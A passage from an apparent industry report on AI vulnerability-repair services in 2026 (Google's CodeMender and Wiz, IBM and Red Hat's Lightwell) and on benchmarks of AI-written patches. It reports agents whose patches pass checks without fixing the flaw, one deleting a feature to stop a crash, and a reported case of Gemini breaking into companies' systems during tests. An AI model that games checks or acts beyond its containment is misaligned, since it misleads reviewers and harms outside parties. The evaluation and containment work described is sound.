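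Customers had less choice. Poireault (2026) reported in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* that CodeMender offered only Gemini models when it opened to customers in July, and that Google promised other companies' models "later this year". By September, Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* listed four models, all versions of Gemini. Models from one family probably miss more of the same flaws than models from different companies do, so this is a weak form of the strategy deSouza described. A customer could get closer to that strategy by scanning code with another company's model and importing the findings into Wiz.

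### Google's claim about its rivals

deSouza wrote in the announcement that other model providers "simply hand security teams a massive, unprioritized list" of alerts, while Google delivers prioritized fixes. This was unfair to Anthropic, whose scans rate the severity of every candidate flaw and whose Claude Security customers were already patching the flaws the product found.

It is also wrong about Amazon, which competes with Google in models and cloud computing. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a testing agent that confirms flaws by exploiting them and supplies "ready-to-implement fixes". AWS says this helps teams put real, high-impact findings first. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, similarly told companies to prioritize by reachability, business impact and exploitability, and CrowdStrike's *Five Steps for Frontier AI Security Readiness* recommends ranking risks by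 "exploitability, not volume".

The narrower claim that Google's advantage is its knowledge of the customer's systems holds up better. Companies that joined Glasswing received a powerful model but had to build much of the surrounding system themselves. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how the security company wrote its own testing harness, the prompts and tools that direct a model through a long task, before it evaluated Mythos Preview. Montenegro and Ashley likewise wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI offered raw capability and left integration to others. Wiz can take into account whether a particular bank has put a flawed program behind a firewall, which a severity rating from Claude can't do. Wiz also accepts findings from Mythos as well as from Google's own tools, so a customer can benefit from Google's knowledge of its systems without using Google's models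 to find the flaws.

### Analysts' questions and Google's answers

Montenegro and Ashley mainly asked whether the parts would work as one platform. Integration was "just starting" when Google closed the Wiz purchase in March, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud with Wiz eye multi-cloud, multi-model security*. In July Constellation described a complete loop in which Wiz picks the code to scan, CodeMender reports flaws back, the Red Agent attacks them, and the Green Agent calls CodeMender to repair them. But Poireault listed Wiz's ability to call CodeMender among the features still to come. So almost two months after the launch, customers apparently could not yet use the link between ranking a flaw and fixing it.

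They also asked how much of the platform would work for companies that use Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. They worried that customers would get visibility everywhere but automatic repairs only, or mainly, inside Google's own cloud. Yinon Costica, a co-founder of Wiz, told analysts that Wiz would keep working with different clouds and different companies' models. There is decent evidence of this for mapping and testing, since one of the attacks Wiz published ran from a chatbot to a database on Amazon's cloud. According to Constellation, CodeMender can run in other clouds or on a company's own machines, which partly answers the question about repairs. Google has not published a comparison showing whether automatic fixes to cloud settings work equally well on every cloud.

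Another problem is who decides whether to buy the platform, since it affects programmers, cloud administrators and security staff, who often answer to different executives. If the head of security buys it, developers have to accept new tools, and if the head of technology buys it, the security team has to check that it works. Google Cloud recommends an executive sponsor and a committee with defined roles, deadlines for fixes and a process for exceptions. This is sensible advice for running the program, but each company still has to decide who pays and who has the final say.

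The analysts doubted that developers would switch to Antigravity, Google's programming environment. Developers could also use CodeMender's preview from the command line or in VS Code, Microsoft's widely used editor, so they didn't have to switch. Montenegro and Ashley also wanted records showing which model wrote each patch and how it was tested. deSouza had promised to track which model produced each patch, but in July full audit logs for CodeMender were still on Google's list of future features.

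Finally, they expected friction with security companies that both partner and compete with Google. There was little sign of a break by the autumn. Palo Alto Networks, which they named, was an early CodeMender customer, and its technology powers a malware-analysis feature in Google's cloud firewall.

### What customers could buy, and the results so far

At launch, interested companies had to contact Google's sales staff. They could already buy Wiz's mapping and monitoring products, Mandiant's consulting and Google Security Operations. The Red Agent had been in public preview, a trial release, since April 22. Wiz's AI code scanner was in private preview, and deSouza wrote only that customers "will be testing" CodeMender.

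*Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) announced CodeMender's public preview on July 21. Customers could use it alone or as part of AI Threat Defense. Wiz later moved the Red Agent from preview to general availability, but CodeMender was still in preview in November.

Google limits its most specialized security model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, to participants in its Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced the program on September 2, with access for more than 650 governments, companies and other partners. Other AI Threat Defense customers use CodeMender with publicly available models.

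Google has not published a price for the platform. Once the preview ends, Google will charge for CodeMender by the number of tokens it processes, so a customer's bill will depend on how much code the customer scans, how deeply, and with which model.

Google has not published measured results for the platform as a whole either. The closest is a case study of Morgan Stanley. In July, deSouza (2026) reported in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that the bank had cut its average time to detect threats by 99.9%, from 45 minutes to 90 seconds or less. A fall from 45 minutes to 90 seconds is a 96.7% cut, and a 99.9% cut would mean detection in under three seconds. The bank had aligned its strategy with the platform's four steps while working with Google Cloud and Wiz, so the result is not quite a test of the finished product. The figure also measures only how fast the bank detects threats, not how fast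 it repairs flaws.

Thales, another of Google's advisers, said an early evaluation of CodeMender showed "the potential" to cut the time needed to discover vulnerabilities by more than 95%. That figure is an estimate, and it applies to discovery, which AI had already made fast.

Wiz says that during the preview, its Red Agent found more than 10,000 critical flaws that outsiders could exploit without logging in, and that 70% of the organizations that switched it on learned of a high or critical flaw they hadn't known about. This is good evidence that the agent finds real problems, since Wiz counted only critical flaws that it had validated. But Wiz didn't say how many flaws the agent missed or how many of those 10,000 flaws its customers have fixed.

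## CodeMender: how Google's agent proves and repairs a flaw

Once Wiz has ranked a company's flaws, CodeMender attacks a copy of the program to prove that a flaw is real, then writes and tests a patch. The attack is a good way to weed out false alarms, but stopping it is much weaker evidence that the patch is correct. When researchers tested 11 other AI agents on difficult flaws in 2026, only about 55% of the patches that stopped the original exploit were correct.

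### From research project to managed service

*Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn) first described the agent on October 6, 2025. Over the six months Google DeepMind had been building it, CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

DeepMind also used CodeMender to strengthen code with no known flaw. In libwebp, a widely used image library, the agent added annotations that make the compiler insert checks on the limits of each block of memory. Attackers once used a memory overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner clicking on anything. Popa and Flynn wrote that the annotations would have made that flaw unexploitable, along with most other overflows in the annotated code. Where this works, it is better than patching because it also protects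 against undiscovered flaws.

In May 2026, Google invited selected experts to test CodeMender through an API, according to AI Directory. Poireault reported that the research project had become a managed service by its public preview in July. It could now build and run exploits to confirm a flaw, whereas the research version had relied on analyzing code. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* noted that customers could use the preview for testing and evaluation, but not in production.

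On July 29 Google also connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free testing service for open source projects. OSS-Fuzz feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash, a method called fuzzing. It has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016, but maintainers had to write the fixes. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that CodeMender now attaches a patch to some of the reports. For now this covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs. Google checks each project's rules first and sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code. Google's engineers also review each patch, which they describe as a temporary measure for the beta phase.

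### One repair, step by step

The agent runs on Google's servers, while a client program on the customer's machine reads files, builds the software and runs the tests. The client sends Google the code snippets the agent needs, along with test results and proposed patches. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel promised "zero retention of source code data", but according to Google Cloud's documentation, the company keeps session data, including code snippets, for up to seven days so customers can resume an interrupted scan. Customers can delete the data sooner, and Google says it doesn't train models on their code.

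If a shop's website puts whatever visitors type into the search box directly into a database command, a visitor could type part of a command and make the site return every customer's record.

CodeMender first has to find the flaw. By default it examines the code file by file, though a customer can ask for a single quick pass or import findings from another scanner.

The agent then tries to prove that the flaw is real. It builds the shop's software and writes an exploit, in this case a search text that asks for everyone's records. It runs the exploit in a sandbox, a closed-off environment on a machine the customer controls. If the records come back, the agent has confirmed the flaw. Google Cloud says the finding stays open if the time limit runs out first.

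Finding the cause can be harder, because a program often fails far from the original mistake. In one of Popa and Flynn's examples, a crash report showed a program overrunning a block of memory, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested elements in an XML file. CodeMender found the mistake with a debugger and a code search tool, and its patch changed only a few lines.

Developers can give the agent instructions before it writes the patch. An example in Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs* tells it to use the company's own safe database function. That would be the right fix for the shop, because such a function never treats a visitor's text as part of a command.

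To test the patch, CodeMender applies it to a copy of the code in the sandbox, builds the program, runs the customer's unit tests (short checks of individual parts of the program) and repeats the exploit. A language model also judges whether the patch has changed anything the program is supposed to do. deSouza wrote in May that the platform "automatically generates tests to verify every fix", but the published instructions mention only the customer's existing tests. A company with few tests should check what tests CodeMender adds before relying on it.

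The developer then sees the changed lines and decides whether to accept them. By default, the software asks before changing each file. Customers can switch these prompts off, but Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* says that no change enters the shared code until a developer has reviewed and approved it.

The last step Google promised is a record of which model wrote the patch, so that a company can recheck that model's work if the model turns out to make a particular mistake. Google's *Combating AI-driven threats* (2026) describes a central internal database that lists the exact model and version that found each flaw, but doesn't say whether the database also lists the model that wrote each patch. Since CodeMender still lacked full audit logs in July and Google deletes session data within a week, customers would be wise to record the model themselves when they accept a patch.

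### What a passing test proves

The flaw may still be present even if the exploit fails against the patched program and the unit tests pass. Those results show only that one particular attack no longer works and that the behavior covered by the tests still works.

In the shop example, a bad patch might reject any search that contains an apostrophe. The patch would stop the exploit if the attack text contained an apostrophe, and it would pass the unit tests if none of them searched for a name like O'Brien. But an attacker could still get in with a command that needs no apostrophe, and a customer looking for books by Flann O'Brien would get an error.

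*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes the general problem. A correct patch will pass this kind of test, but so will some patches that leave the flaw reachable by another route. An expert can usually work out the cause and judge the patch reliably, but this takes too much work for today's backlogs.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a Ruby program calls a function with 15 or more arguments (the values passed to the function), mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into a list. For one kind of assignment, the compiler used the wrong threshold and left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program still handled them as a list, so it treated an ordinary value as the location of a list and read memory it should not have.

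The developers corrected the threshold in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check where the program crashed, to make sure the value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but the same mistake still caused a bad memory read in other functions. Worse, if the first argument happened to be a list, the program mistook it for the full set of arguments and continued with the wrong data, an error that might go unnoticed, unlike a crash.

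### How often AI-written patches are correct

Google has published little about how well CodeMender performs. The 72 fixes from 2025 show that it could write patches worth contributing to real projects, but people reviewed them first, and Google didn't say how many patches the reviewers rejected. Popa and Flynn expected to publish technical papers "in the coming months". According to a May 2026 article reposted on longform.social, Google had said nothing about CodeMender's performance since its launch. The July announcement included praise from Salesforce, Robinhood and Palo Alto Networks, but no success rate.

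Independent evidence goes back to the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call it the largest competition so far for AI systems that find and fix flaws without human help. A DARPA contest held from 2014 to 2016 used simplified programs on an artificial computer design. The AI Cyber Challenge used real open source software of the kind that hospitals and energy companies depend on, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on one of the top three systems. The systems could use the internet only to reach approved AI models and the resources they needed to run. Finalists had to publish their code.

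For the final, security experts wrote 63 new flaws by hand, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java, so that the models could not simply reproduce published fixes from memory. Shen and colleagues cite a study which found that 16% to 38% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were still wrong. The study examined patches from Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

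PatchBench, which Shen and colleagues published in September 2026, tested newer models more strictly. They gave 11 agents 213 repair tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. Each task included the code, a working exploit and the crash report. They moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code to make memorized fixes useless. They also chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so an agent couldn't find the right place from the report alone.

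The researchers then generated variants of each exploit, typically a few dozen, along with harmless inputs. They counted a patch as correct if it stopped every variant, passed the project's unit tests and gave the same output on harmless inputs as a version they had repaired themselves.

| Agent and model | Original exploit stopped | All variants stopped | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
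| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, both of these models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

On average, about 55% of the patches that stopped the original exploit were correct (45.3 ÷ 83.1). Without the comparison of outputs, another 8.1% of the tasks would have counted as solved, so about 85% of the patches that passed all the other checks, including unit tests and further attacks, were correct (45.3 ÷ 53.4). CodeMender's instructions describe running the original exploit and the unit tests, which is stricter than running the exploit alone but looser than PatchBench's full set of attacks. If its patches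 were like these agents' patches, between 55% and 85% of those that passed would be correct. Google's AI judge might raise that share, but Google hasn't published a measurement of how much the judge catches.

Both Gemini models in the table were available in CodeMender when the preview opened, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the default. Their scores don't measure CodeMender's performance, because they ran in OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent without DeepMind's security tools. CodeMender had also changed its default to Gemini 3.7 Flash by September. PatchBench is also harder than ordinary repair work. In SEC-bench, an older set of 300 tasks, only 92 had a cause outside the functions in the crash report. However, the PatchBench scores are slightly too high. The researchers reviewed patches that had passed every check and found that about 7% of those from Codex and Atlantis still left part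 of the cause unfixed.

SEC-bench shows why high scores on well-known flaws can mislead. Codex passed 97.3% of its tasks, but the benchmark tested only whether the original exploit still worked. About a quarter of the patches that three leading agents wrote for SEC-bench closely resembled the developers' published fixes, probably because the models had seen those fixes in training, which isn't possible for a newly discovered flaw.

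The agents' most common mistake, as in the mruby example, was only adding a guard near the crash. Half of the Codex patches that stopped the exploit but failed a later check did this. Some patches stopped the crash by removing a feature. In nDPI, a program that analyzes network traffic, Buttercup deleted the entire block of code that read details of encrypted connections. Increasing the budget from $5 to $25 per task raised Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and that of OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash from 44.1% to 46.4%.

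The results also raise a doubt about Google's claim that CodeMender's harness of tools and instructions makes it better at fixing flaws than a model alone. Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck were the top three systems in DARPA's competition, but general-purpose agents using the same models did better. Some of the specialized instructions had been written for weaker models and hindered stronger ones. One part of Atlantis confined every patch to a single function. Google says it updates CodeMender's harness continuously, which should help, but only a published comparison would show whether the harness improves on the model alone.

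One promising way to improve patches is to keep attacking them. *P2Patch* (2026) tested this on 101 publicly known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. After the system accepted a patch, an AI attacker looked for another way to exploit the same flaw and found one in 41% of runs. The system then had to stop that attack too. On security tests withheld from the system, this raised its score from 0.781 to 0.847 on one measure and from 0.421 to 0.625 on another. The method doesn't prove that a patch is complete, but it resembles a real attack more closely than rerunning an old exploit does. CodeMender may already do some of this, since Popa and Flynn listed fuzzing among its tools, but the customer instructions describe only a rerun of the original exploit.

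More testing also creates more work for reviewers. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an audit of 877 AI-written patches for ordinary software bugs, all of which had passed the standard tests. Running all the developers' own tests showed that 68 were wrong. Automatically generated tests then compared each patch with the official fix and found suspicious differences in 260. People examined 77 of these patches and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. The developer's final review is therefore valuable, but it won't catch every bad patch, especially if there are dozens to approve.

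### How Google scans its own code

Google uses similar agents on the software it runs itself. In June, *How Google Cloud Security uses AI internally* (Betz and Shah, 2026) described a pipeline in which one agent reproduces a crash, a second traces the path that led to it, a third writes a fix, and a fourth rebuilds the program and runs the tests. A person then reviews the fixes that pass.

When teams simply had a model scan their code, fewer than 7% of the flaws it reported were real. Google responded with Mantis, a system that first summarizes each file, then each folder, then the whole program. One agent uses the summaries to decide where to look, and others investigate those places, remove duplicates, challenge the findings and try out exploits. The summaries cut the amount of text the models have to process by more than 85%. Google has published the core instructions for Mantis but keeps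 a fuller version for itself.

By September 18, Google's agents were scanning every code change bound for its infrastructure. *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* (Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, 2026) reports that the scans cover hundreds of millions of lines of code and stop hundreds of vulnerabilities a month before they reach the code base or live systems. This is the best time to catch a flaw, because no customer has installed the code and nobody needs a backport. But it is hard to judge the agents' accuracy from a monthly count without the number of false alarms or missed flaws.

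Google's systems also automatically detect when a new patch has degraded a service and undo the change, a safeguard that many of its customers lack. Google could therefore quickly reverse a patch that caused an outage, but an incorrect patch of the kind PatchBench exposed could still get through if it made software return wrong results without slowing or crashing anything. A company that adopts CodeMender without a similar way to undo changes takes a bigger risk with each patch.

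### Keeping the exploits contained

An agent that proves flaws by exploiting them needs firm limits, including isolation. Gemini broke into three real companies' systems during tests in 2026, The Indian Express reported that September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

In November Google announced more controls for CodeMender. Pogorelec reported that customers can run exploits either in a sandbox enforced by the operating system or in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A person can also check the agent's commands and file changes before they take effect. The instructions from August had already described a sandbox and prompts before each file change.

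The sandbox and the prompts are on by default, but a developer can turn off either or both. Other options let the agent read files outside the project or ignore the list of forbidden commands. The sandbox still contains the exploit if developers skip only the prompts, but if they turn off both, an AI-written exploit can run on an ordinary work computer with nobody checking it first. It is safer to let CodeMender run unattended only on a machine that holds no passwords and can't reach live systems.

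### Less restricted models for vetted defenders

Google reserves its most capable security models for organizations it has vetted, because a model that can write exploits for defenders can also write them for attackers. It began doing this on July 21 with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it offered to governments and trusted partners through CodeMender. The Fairwind Program later formalized this kind of access.

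Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as priorities. Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Members may use the models only for defense or academic research, which can include simulating authorized attacks, reverse-engineering software and analyzing malware. They must use phishing-resistant logins and track which employees use the models, and they may not share or resell access.

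On October 1 Google began releasing a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, to selected defenders in the program. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that, according to Google, the model had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. Removing the guardrails makes sense for this work because a model can't prove that a flaw is real if its guardrails stop it from writing an exploit.

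Only some Fairwind members get Google's specialized security models, and those members can give access only to their internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams. A small hospital that hires an outside firm for all its security work may have nobody on staff who qualifies.

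## Project Lightwell: the $5 billion commitment and what subscribers get

Project Lightwell is for open source code that a customer's developers didn't write, whereas CodeMender repairs code they can change. IBM and Red Hat sell access to repaired versions of open source components for about $1 million a year, or $5 million for customers who also want to send in flaws for repair. The subscriber benefits are fairly clear, but the $5 billion commitment is much vaguer because IBM has not said when it will spend the money or how much of it is new.

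### The May 28 announcement

In the announcement, IBM and Red Hat promised $5 billion, "new frontier AI capabilities" and more than 20,000 engineers to help companies secure open source software. They planned a subscription clearinghouse where companies could report flaws confidentially and receive tested patches for the versions they run. IBM and Red Hat would share the fixes with the upstream projects. As evidence of the need, they quoted Anthropic's projection of nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

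They named 11 early adopters, all in finance. Nine are banks (Bank of America, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorganChase, Morgan Stanley, Royal Bank of Canada, State Street and Wells Fargo), and the other two are the card companies Mastercard and Visa.

The idea came partly from customers like these. Red Hat's chief product officer, Ashesh Badani, said in The Stack's *Red Hat's $5 billion answer to Mythos* that customers with access to Anthropic's model had started to wonder how exposed they were. Red Hat first offered to help with the software it distributes, but customers wanted the same assurance for every open source package they ran in production.

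The list of names is good evidence that large financial firms want help with this problem, but weaker evidence that they have settled on Lightwell. Citi and JPMorganChase also joined Akrites, while Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Royal Bank of Canada joined the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance. Morgan Stanley was also advising Google on AI Threat Defense. IBM has not said what any of the 11 pays.

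### What the $5 billion covers

IBM has not disclosed how many years the $5 billion covers, what it will pay for, or how much of it IBM would have spent on open source anyway. *Arvind Krishna's Letter to IBM Investors* (Krishna, 2026), which IBM submitted to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on July 14, repeats the figure without a period or a breakdown. In the same letter, Krishna, IBM's chief executive, gives more detail about quantum computing, in which IBM plans to invest more than $10 billion "over the next five years" for uses including research, capital spending, manufacturing and acquisitions.

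IBM's forecasts suggest that little of the money is extra spending in 2026. On the July 22 earnings call, transcribed in Statementdog's *International Business Machines Corporation (IBM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Krishna still expected free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, to grow by about $1 billion this year. IBM had generated $4.8 billion in the first half, so another $5 billion of spending within the year would have been noticeable. But Krishna was also cutting costs elsewhere, and the savings could pay for some new work.

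It is also unclear who the 20,000 engineers are. IBM and Red Hat wrote in May that they would "deploy" them, and Infosecurity Magazine described them as in-house staff. IBM's product page, *Lightwell* (2026), calls them "dedicated engineers". "In-house" suggests existing employees, but IBM has not said how many are new hires, how many moved from other jobs, and how many are doing the same work as before. The May announcement contrasted IBM and Red Hat with technology companies that use AI to cut technical staff, but that contrast would hold even if the two companies had only kept the engineers they already had.

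The 20,000 engineers probably don't all work on Lightwell full time. If each cost $100,000 a year (an invented figure), their pay alone would total $2 billion a year and use up the $5 billion in two and a half years. Covering that would take 2,000 customers paying $1 million a year each, while Krishna's goal for the first months was to sign up hundreds. Lightwell could be losing money at first, as new businesses often do, but more likely many of these engineers still spend much of their time on IBM's and Red Hat's other products.

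Some of the money presumably goes to computing. Red Hat's chief executive, Matt Hicks, told CRN in August that Lightwell "required commitment from us and IBM just on the infrastructure required" (*Red Hat CEO Matt Hicks*), but he didn't give an amount.

### From Red Hat's own products to other people's code

Red Hat has sold a similar service for decades. Its best-known product, Red Hat Enterprise Linux, is an operating system made of open source programs that Red Hat selects, tests and keeps stable, so an application built for one major version should keep working after later updates to that version. Red Hat also backports upstream fixes to the versions its customers use. Anyone can get the upstream code for free, so customers mostly pay for the maintenance.

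Krishna told investors that open source projects release a new version about every six months, while a useful business application tends to run for seven to ten years. At that rate, 14 to 20 newer versions of a component might come out while the application is in use, and its maintainers will fix only the latest one or two.

The Stack wrote that Lightwell "is exactly what Red Hat has always done", since Red Hat has long backported security patches for its customers and contributed them upstream. The delivery is also similar, because customers point their build tools (the programs that assemble an application from its parts) at Red Hat's collection of packages. Badani described Lightwell as an addition to the existing business. Red Hat still maintains Linux and Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, and will now also fix flaws in particular packages and libraries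 outside its products.

That addition is large because Red Hat no longer chooses the code. It can limit its own products to software its engineers know well, but under Lightwell it has to deal with whatever its customers' developers have downloaded over the years, including independent libraries, programming tools, AI frameworks and systems for streaming data. Julio Guijarro, Red Hat's chief technology officer for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said some customers have hundreds of copies of the same library in different versions and variants. IBM uses more than 62,000 open source packages and claims deep expertise in just over 10,000 of them.

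Hicks told CRN that Red Hat's staff are experts in the Linux kernel but "not necessarily the experts" in this wider range of software. He called the move "a big leap for us" and said he had told many customers that Red Hat wasn't sure it wanted to be in this business. Krishna was more confident. He said that five years ago the work would have needed "an army of people", with specialists in each component, and might not have been profitable. IBM has since built what he called "kind of a factory using AI models", which can patch code that nobody at the company knows well.

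The complaint that Lightwell is old work under a new name is about half right. The method is old, but Red Hat now applies it to the software it has the least experience with, where it is probably most likely to get a fix wrong. The complaint casts more doubt on the $5 billion figure, because if Red Hat was already doing much of this work, IBM may be counting money it would have spent anyway.

### The two subscriptions

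On July 8, IBM (2026) launched two offerings and dropped the word "Project" from the name. Lightwell Network is a catalog of repaired components. A customer's build tools fetch the components from Lightwell's repositories, alongside the public repositories they already use. Each package comes with its source code, an SBOM and a digital signature that lets the customer check that nobody has altered the package since Red Hat built it.

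Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier includes the Network. A member that finds a flaw in the version it runs can also report it privately and request a fix for that version during the embargo. Red Hat checks whether newly found flaws are real and handles their disclosure.

| | Lightwell Network | Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier |
|---|---|---|
| Who could join in July | Any enterprise customer | Selected financial firms |
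| Repaired packages, source code and SBOMs | Yes | Yes |
| Fixes on request for a member's own versions | No | Yes |
| Checking and disclosure of new flaws | No | Yes |
| Price per customer account | Just under $1 million a year | $5 million |

IBM planned to open the Clearinghouse to government, healthcare and telecommunications later, saying each industry needed its own legal and disclosure arrangements. Máirín Duffy, an engineer at Red Hat, told Infosecurity Magazine that members must also have access to a model suited to security work, such as Mythos, and already have vulnerability reports to submit. The Clearinghouse is therefore for companies that can find flaws but can't repair them fast enough.

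Companies that write mostly in Python should check the catalog before they subscribe. IBM named both Java and Python when it launched the Network, but in late October its product page listed Java as the initial focus and PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, among the planned expansions.

### How Red Hat set the price

The prices come from interviews and the earnings call. Krishna told investors that the Network costs $1 million a year. Hicks said it costs slightly less than that and that the Clearinghouse costs $5 million. He said both prices apply to a whole customer account.

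Hicks said Red Hat imagined a customer with the best AI skills in the world asking whether it could fix the problem itself for the same money, and chose prices that would make the answer "a clear no". At a hypothetical $100,000 per engineer, $1 million would pay for ten people. Ten people couldn't maintain a bank's hundreds of versions of one library, so the price looks reasonable for a bank. A company with a few applications might need only two or three engineers but would pay the same price. The price is clearly a barrier for smaller companies, though Hicks said Red Hat "didn't want price to be a barrier".

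IBM could make the business profitable by selling the same fixes to many customers, since developing a backport costs about the same whether one company uses it or 500 do. Krishna also expects IBM to learn more from each new customer about which repairs companies want, which would make the catalog more useful to the next one. He estimated the potential market at $5 billion to $15 billion. If he meant yearly sales, even the low end would take 5,000 customers at the Network's price, or 1,000 at the Clearinghouse's.

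Lightwell can also help IBM sell other products. Hicks warned that Red Hat would soon release more fixes than customers could understand, and recommended IBM Concert, a separate product, for deciding which ones matter to a particular company. Google wants to solve the same ranking problem with Wiz. Hicks also called Lightwell a "conversation lead and opener" for selling Red Hat's Linux and other established products.

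The terms are likely to change. Hicks said Red Hat would repackage the subscriptions, perhaps by industry or programming language, and he usually asks customers to give the company until January. Badani expects "a shakeout" that leaves only two or three groups doing this kind of work. A company that relies on Lightwell to keep old versions safe should plan for the service ending or becoming too expensive, because it would then need another source of fixes for new flaws in those versions.

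### Wider access since August

On August 4, IBM (2026) offered Lightwell free to more than 185 research universities and 100 nongovernmental organizations and think tanks in the United States, and said it would begin enrolling them that month. They get the Network's catalog and some help fitting the repaired packages into their systems. They don't have to show IBM their own code, data or research. At the list price of $1 million a year, 285 subscriptions would be worth about $285 million annually, but IBM gives up far less than that, because another copy of an existing fix costs very little and few of these institutions would have paid the list price.

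The offer covers some organizations that lack security engineers, but small companies, local governments and institutions outside the United States still have to pay or do without. The announcement named the same 11 financial firms as in May. Krishna had added "and more" to the list in July without naming the others.

On October 6, IBM (2026) announced that the Clearinghouse was generally available. Business customers could now submit particular open source components for "priority review and remediation". It is unclear how open the service became. The announcement left "Premier" out of the name and gave no price. Later that month, IBM's product page still said Clearinghouse Premier was for preselected customers in critical infrastructure, with a broader release planned. The page may have been out of date, or IBM may have kept a more exclusive tier. IBM also hasn't said whether new members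 still need access to a model like Mythos.

On December 1, IBM and Red Hat began selling the same Network subscription through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for business software, using private offers made to individual customers. Companies that have committed to spend a certain amount with AWS can count the subscription toward it if their contract allows, so they may need little or no new budget for Lightwell.

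### Who decides what gets fixed

Before the July launch, Badani told The Stack that there would probably be a "read-only mode" for customers who just wanted patches and a premium option for those who wanted a say in which packages Lightwell covered. Premium places might be limited, and industry bodies might take some of them.

The finished products largely fit that description. A Clearinghouse member can report a flaw and get priority, while a Network subscriber gets what is in the catalog. Banks use many of the same components as everyone else, so other customers will often benefit from the banks' choices. But a hospital may depend on a medical imaging library that no bank uses, and if it can't afford the Clearinghouse, it has no comparable way to get that library prioritized.

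Money was also only one barrier under the conditions Duffy described. Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may use their most capable security models, and Red Hat chose Clearinghouse members from the companies with access. The companies with the most influence over Lightwell's work were therefore already among the best protected. Red Hat had a practical reason to choose them, since they have the reports of vulnerabilities that need fixing, but the choice makes Lightwell's priorities depend partly on which companies the AI developers trust.

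### Paid fixes and the promise to go upstream

The other objection is that volunteers wrote much of this code and gave it away, and now companies have to pay IBM to make it safe. Guijarro said Red Hat fixes code first for paying members and then upstream. He compared this to Linux, where users can buy commercial support or wait for the upstream patch. Hicks said some customers had told him, "I didn't want to have to pay any bill on this." He replied that companies shouldn't have been downloading software from the internet and trusting it.

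Hicks also defended the secrecy. Open source developers used to discuss flaws openly, because most were so hard to exploit that a description did little harm. AI can now turn many of those descriptions into working attacks. Developers already shared fixes for the worst flaws with a small trusted group first, and Hicks thinks this has to become normal practice.

Red Hat's main reply is that it follows what it calls an "upstream-always" model, submitting security fixes to the original project, whose maintainers review them and decide whether to accept them. Hicks called this "the only way I think open source sustains". This is a good answer for newly discovered flaws that are still present in the current version, because once the maintainers accept a fix, everyone can have it for free, including people who don't subscribe to Lightwell.

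The promise to contribute fixes upstream helps non-subscribers less with backports. Suppose a project fixed a flaw in this year's release but stopped maintaining its 2019 release long ago. It may have nowhere to put a patch for the old version. If so, someone who still runs the 2019 release without a subscription gets nothing from the promise, even though fixes for old versions are Lightwell's main selling point. In October IBM promised to contribute "applicable fixes" upstream but didn't define "applicable".

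Users who wait for the upstream version also don't know how long it will take. Red Hat has not published a standard period. It told The Stack it had to balance giving its customers time to patch against the risk that attackers would start exploiting the flaw, while also satisfying regulators in several industries. The wait also depends on maintainers, who were already short of time when Anthropic began sending them reports. A report with a tested patch is less work for them than a report alone, but someone still has to review it.

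If a project is slow to accept a fix, Red Hat could keep its own altered copy of the code, known as a fork. Badani said Red Hat doesn't want to be left owning forks, so it may join more projects and help them move faster. That would help everyone who uses those projects, including non-subscribers. In May, IBM listed such work among the 20,000 engineers' duties, but it has not said how many of them are doing it.

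## How Lightwell makes a fix, and what it has delivered

Lightwell's engineers repair the old version of a component so customers don't have to install a new one. By October 6, IBM and Red Hat had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries this way. They did not name the libraries or say how serious the flaws were, so outsiders can't check the most important result the two companies have announced.

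### From a customer's report to a signed package

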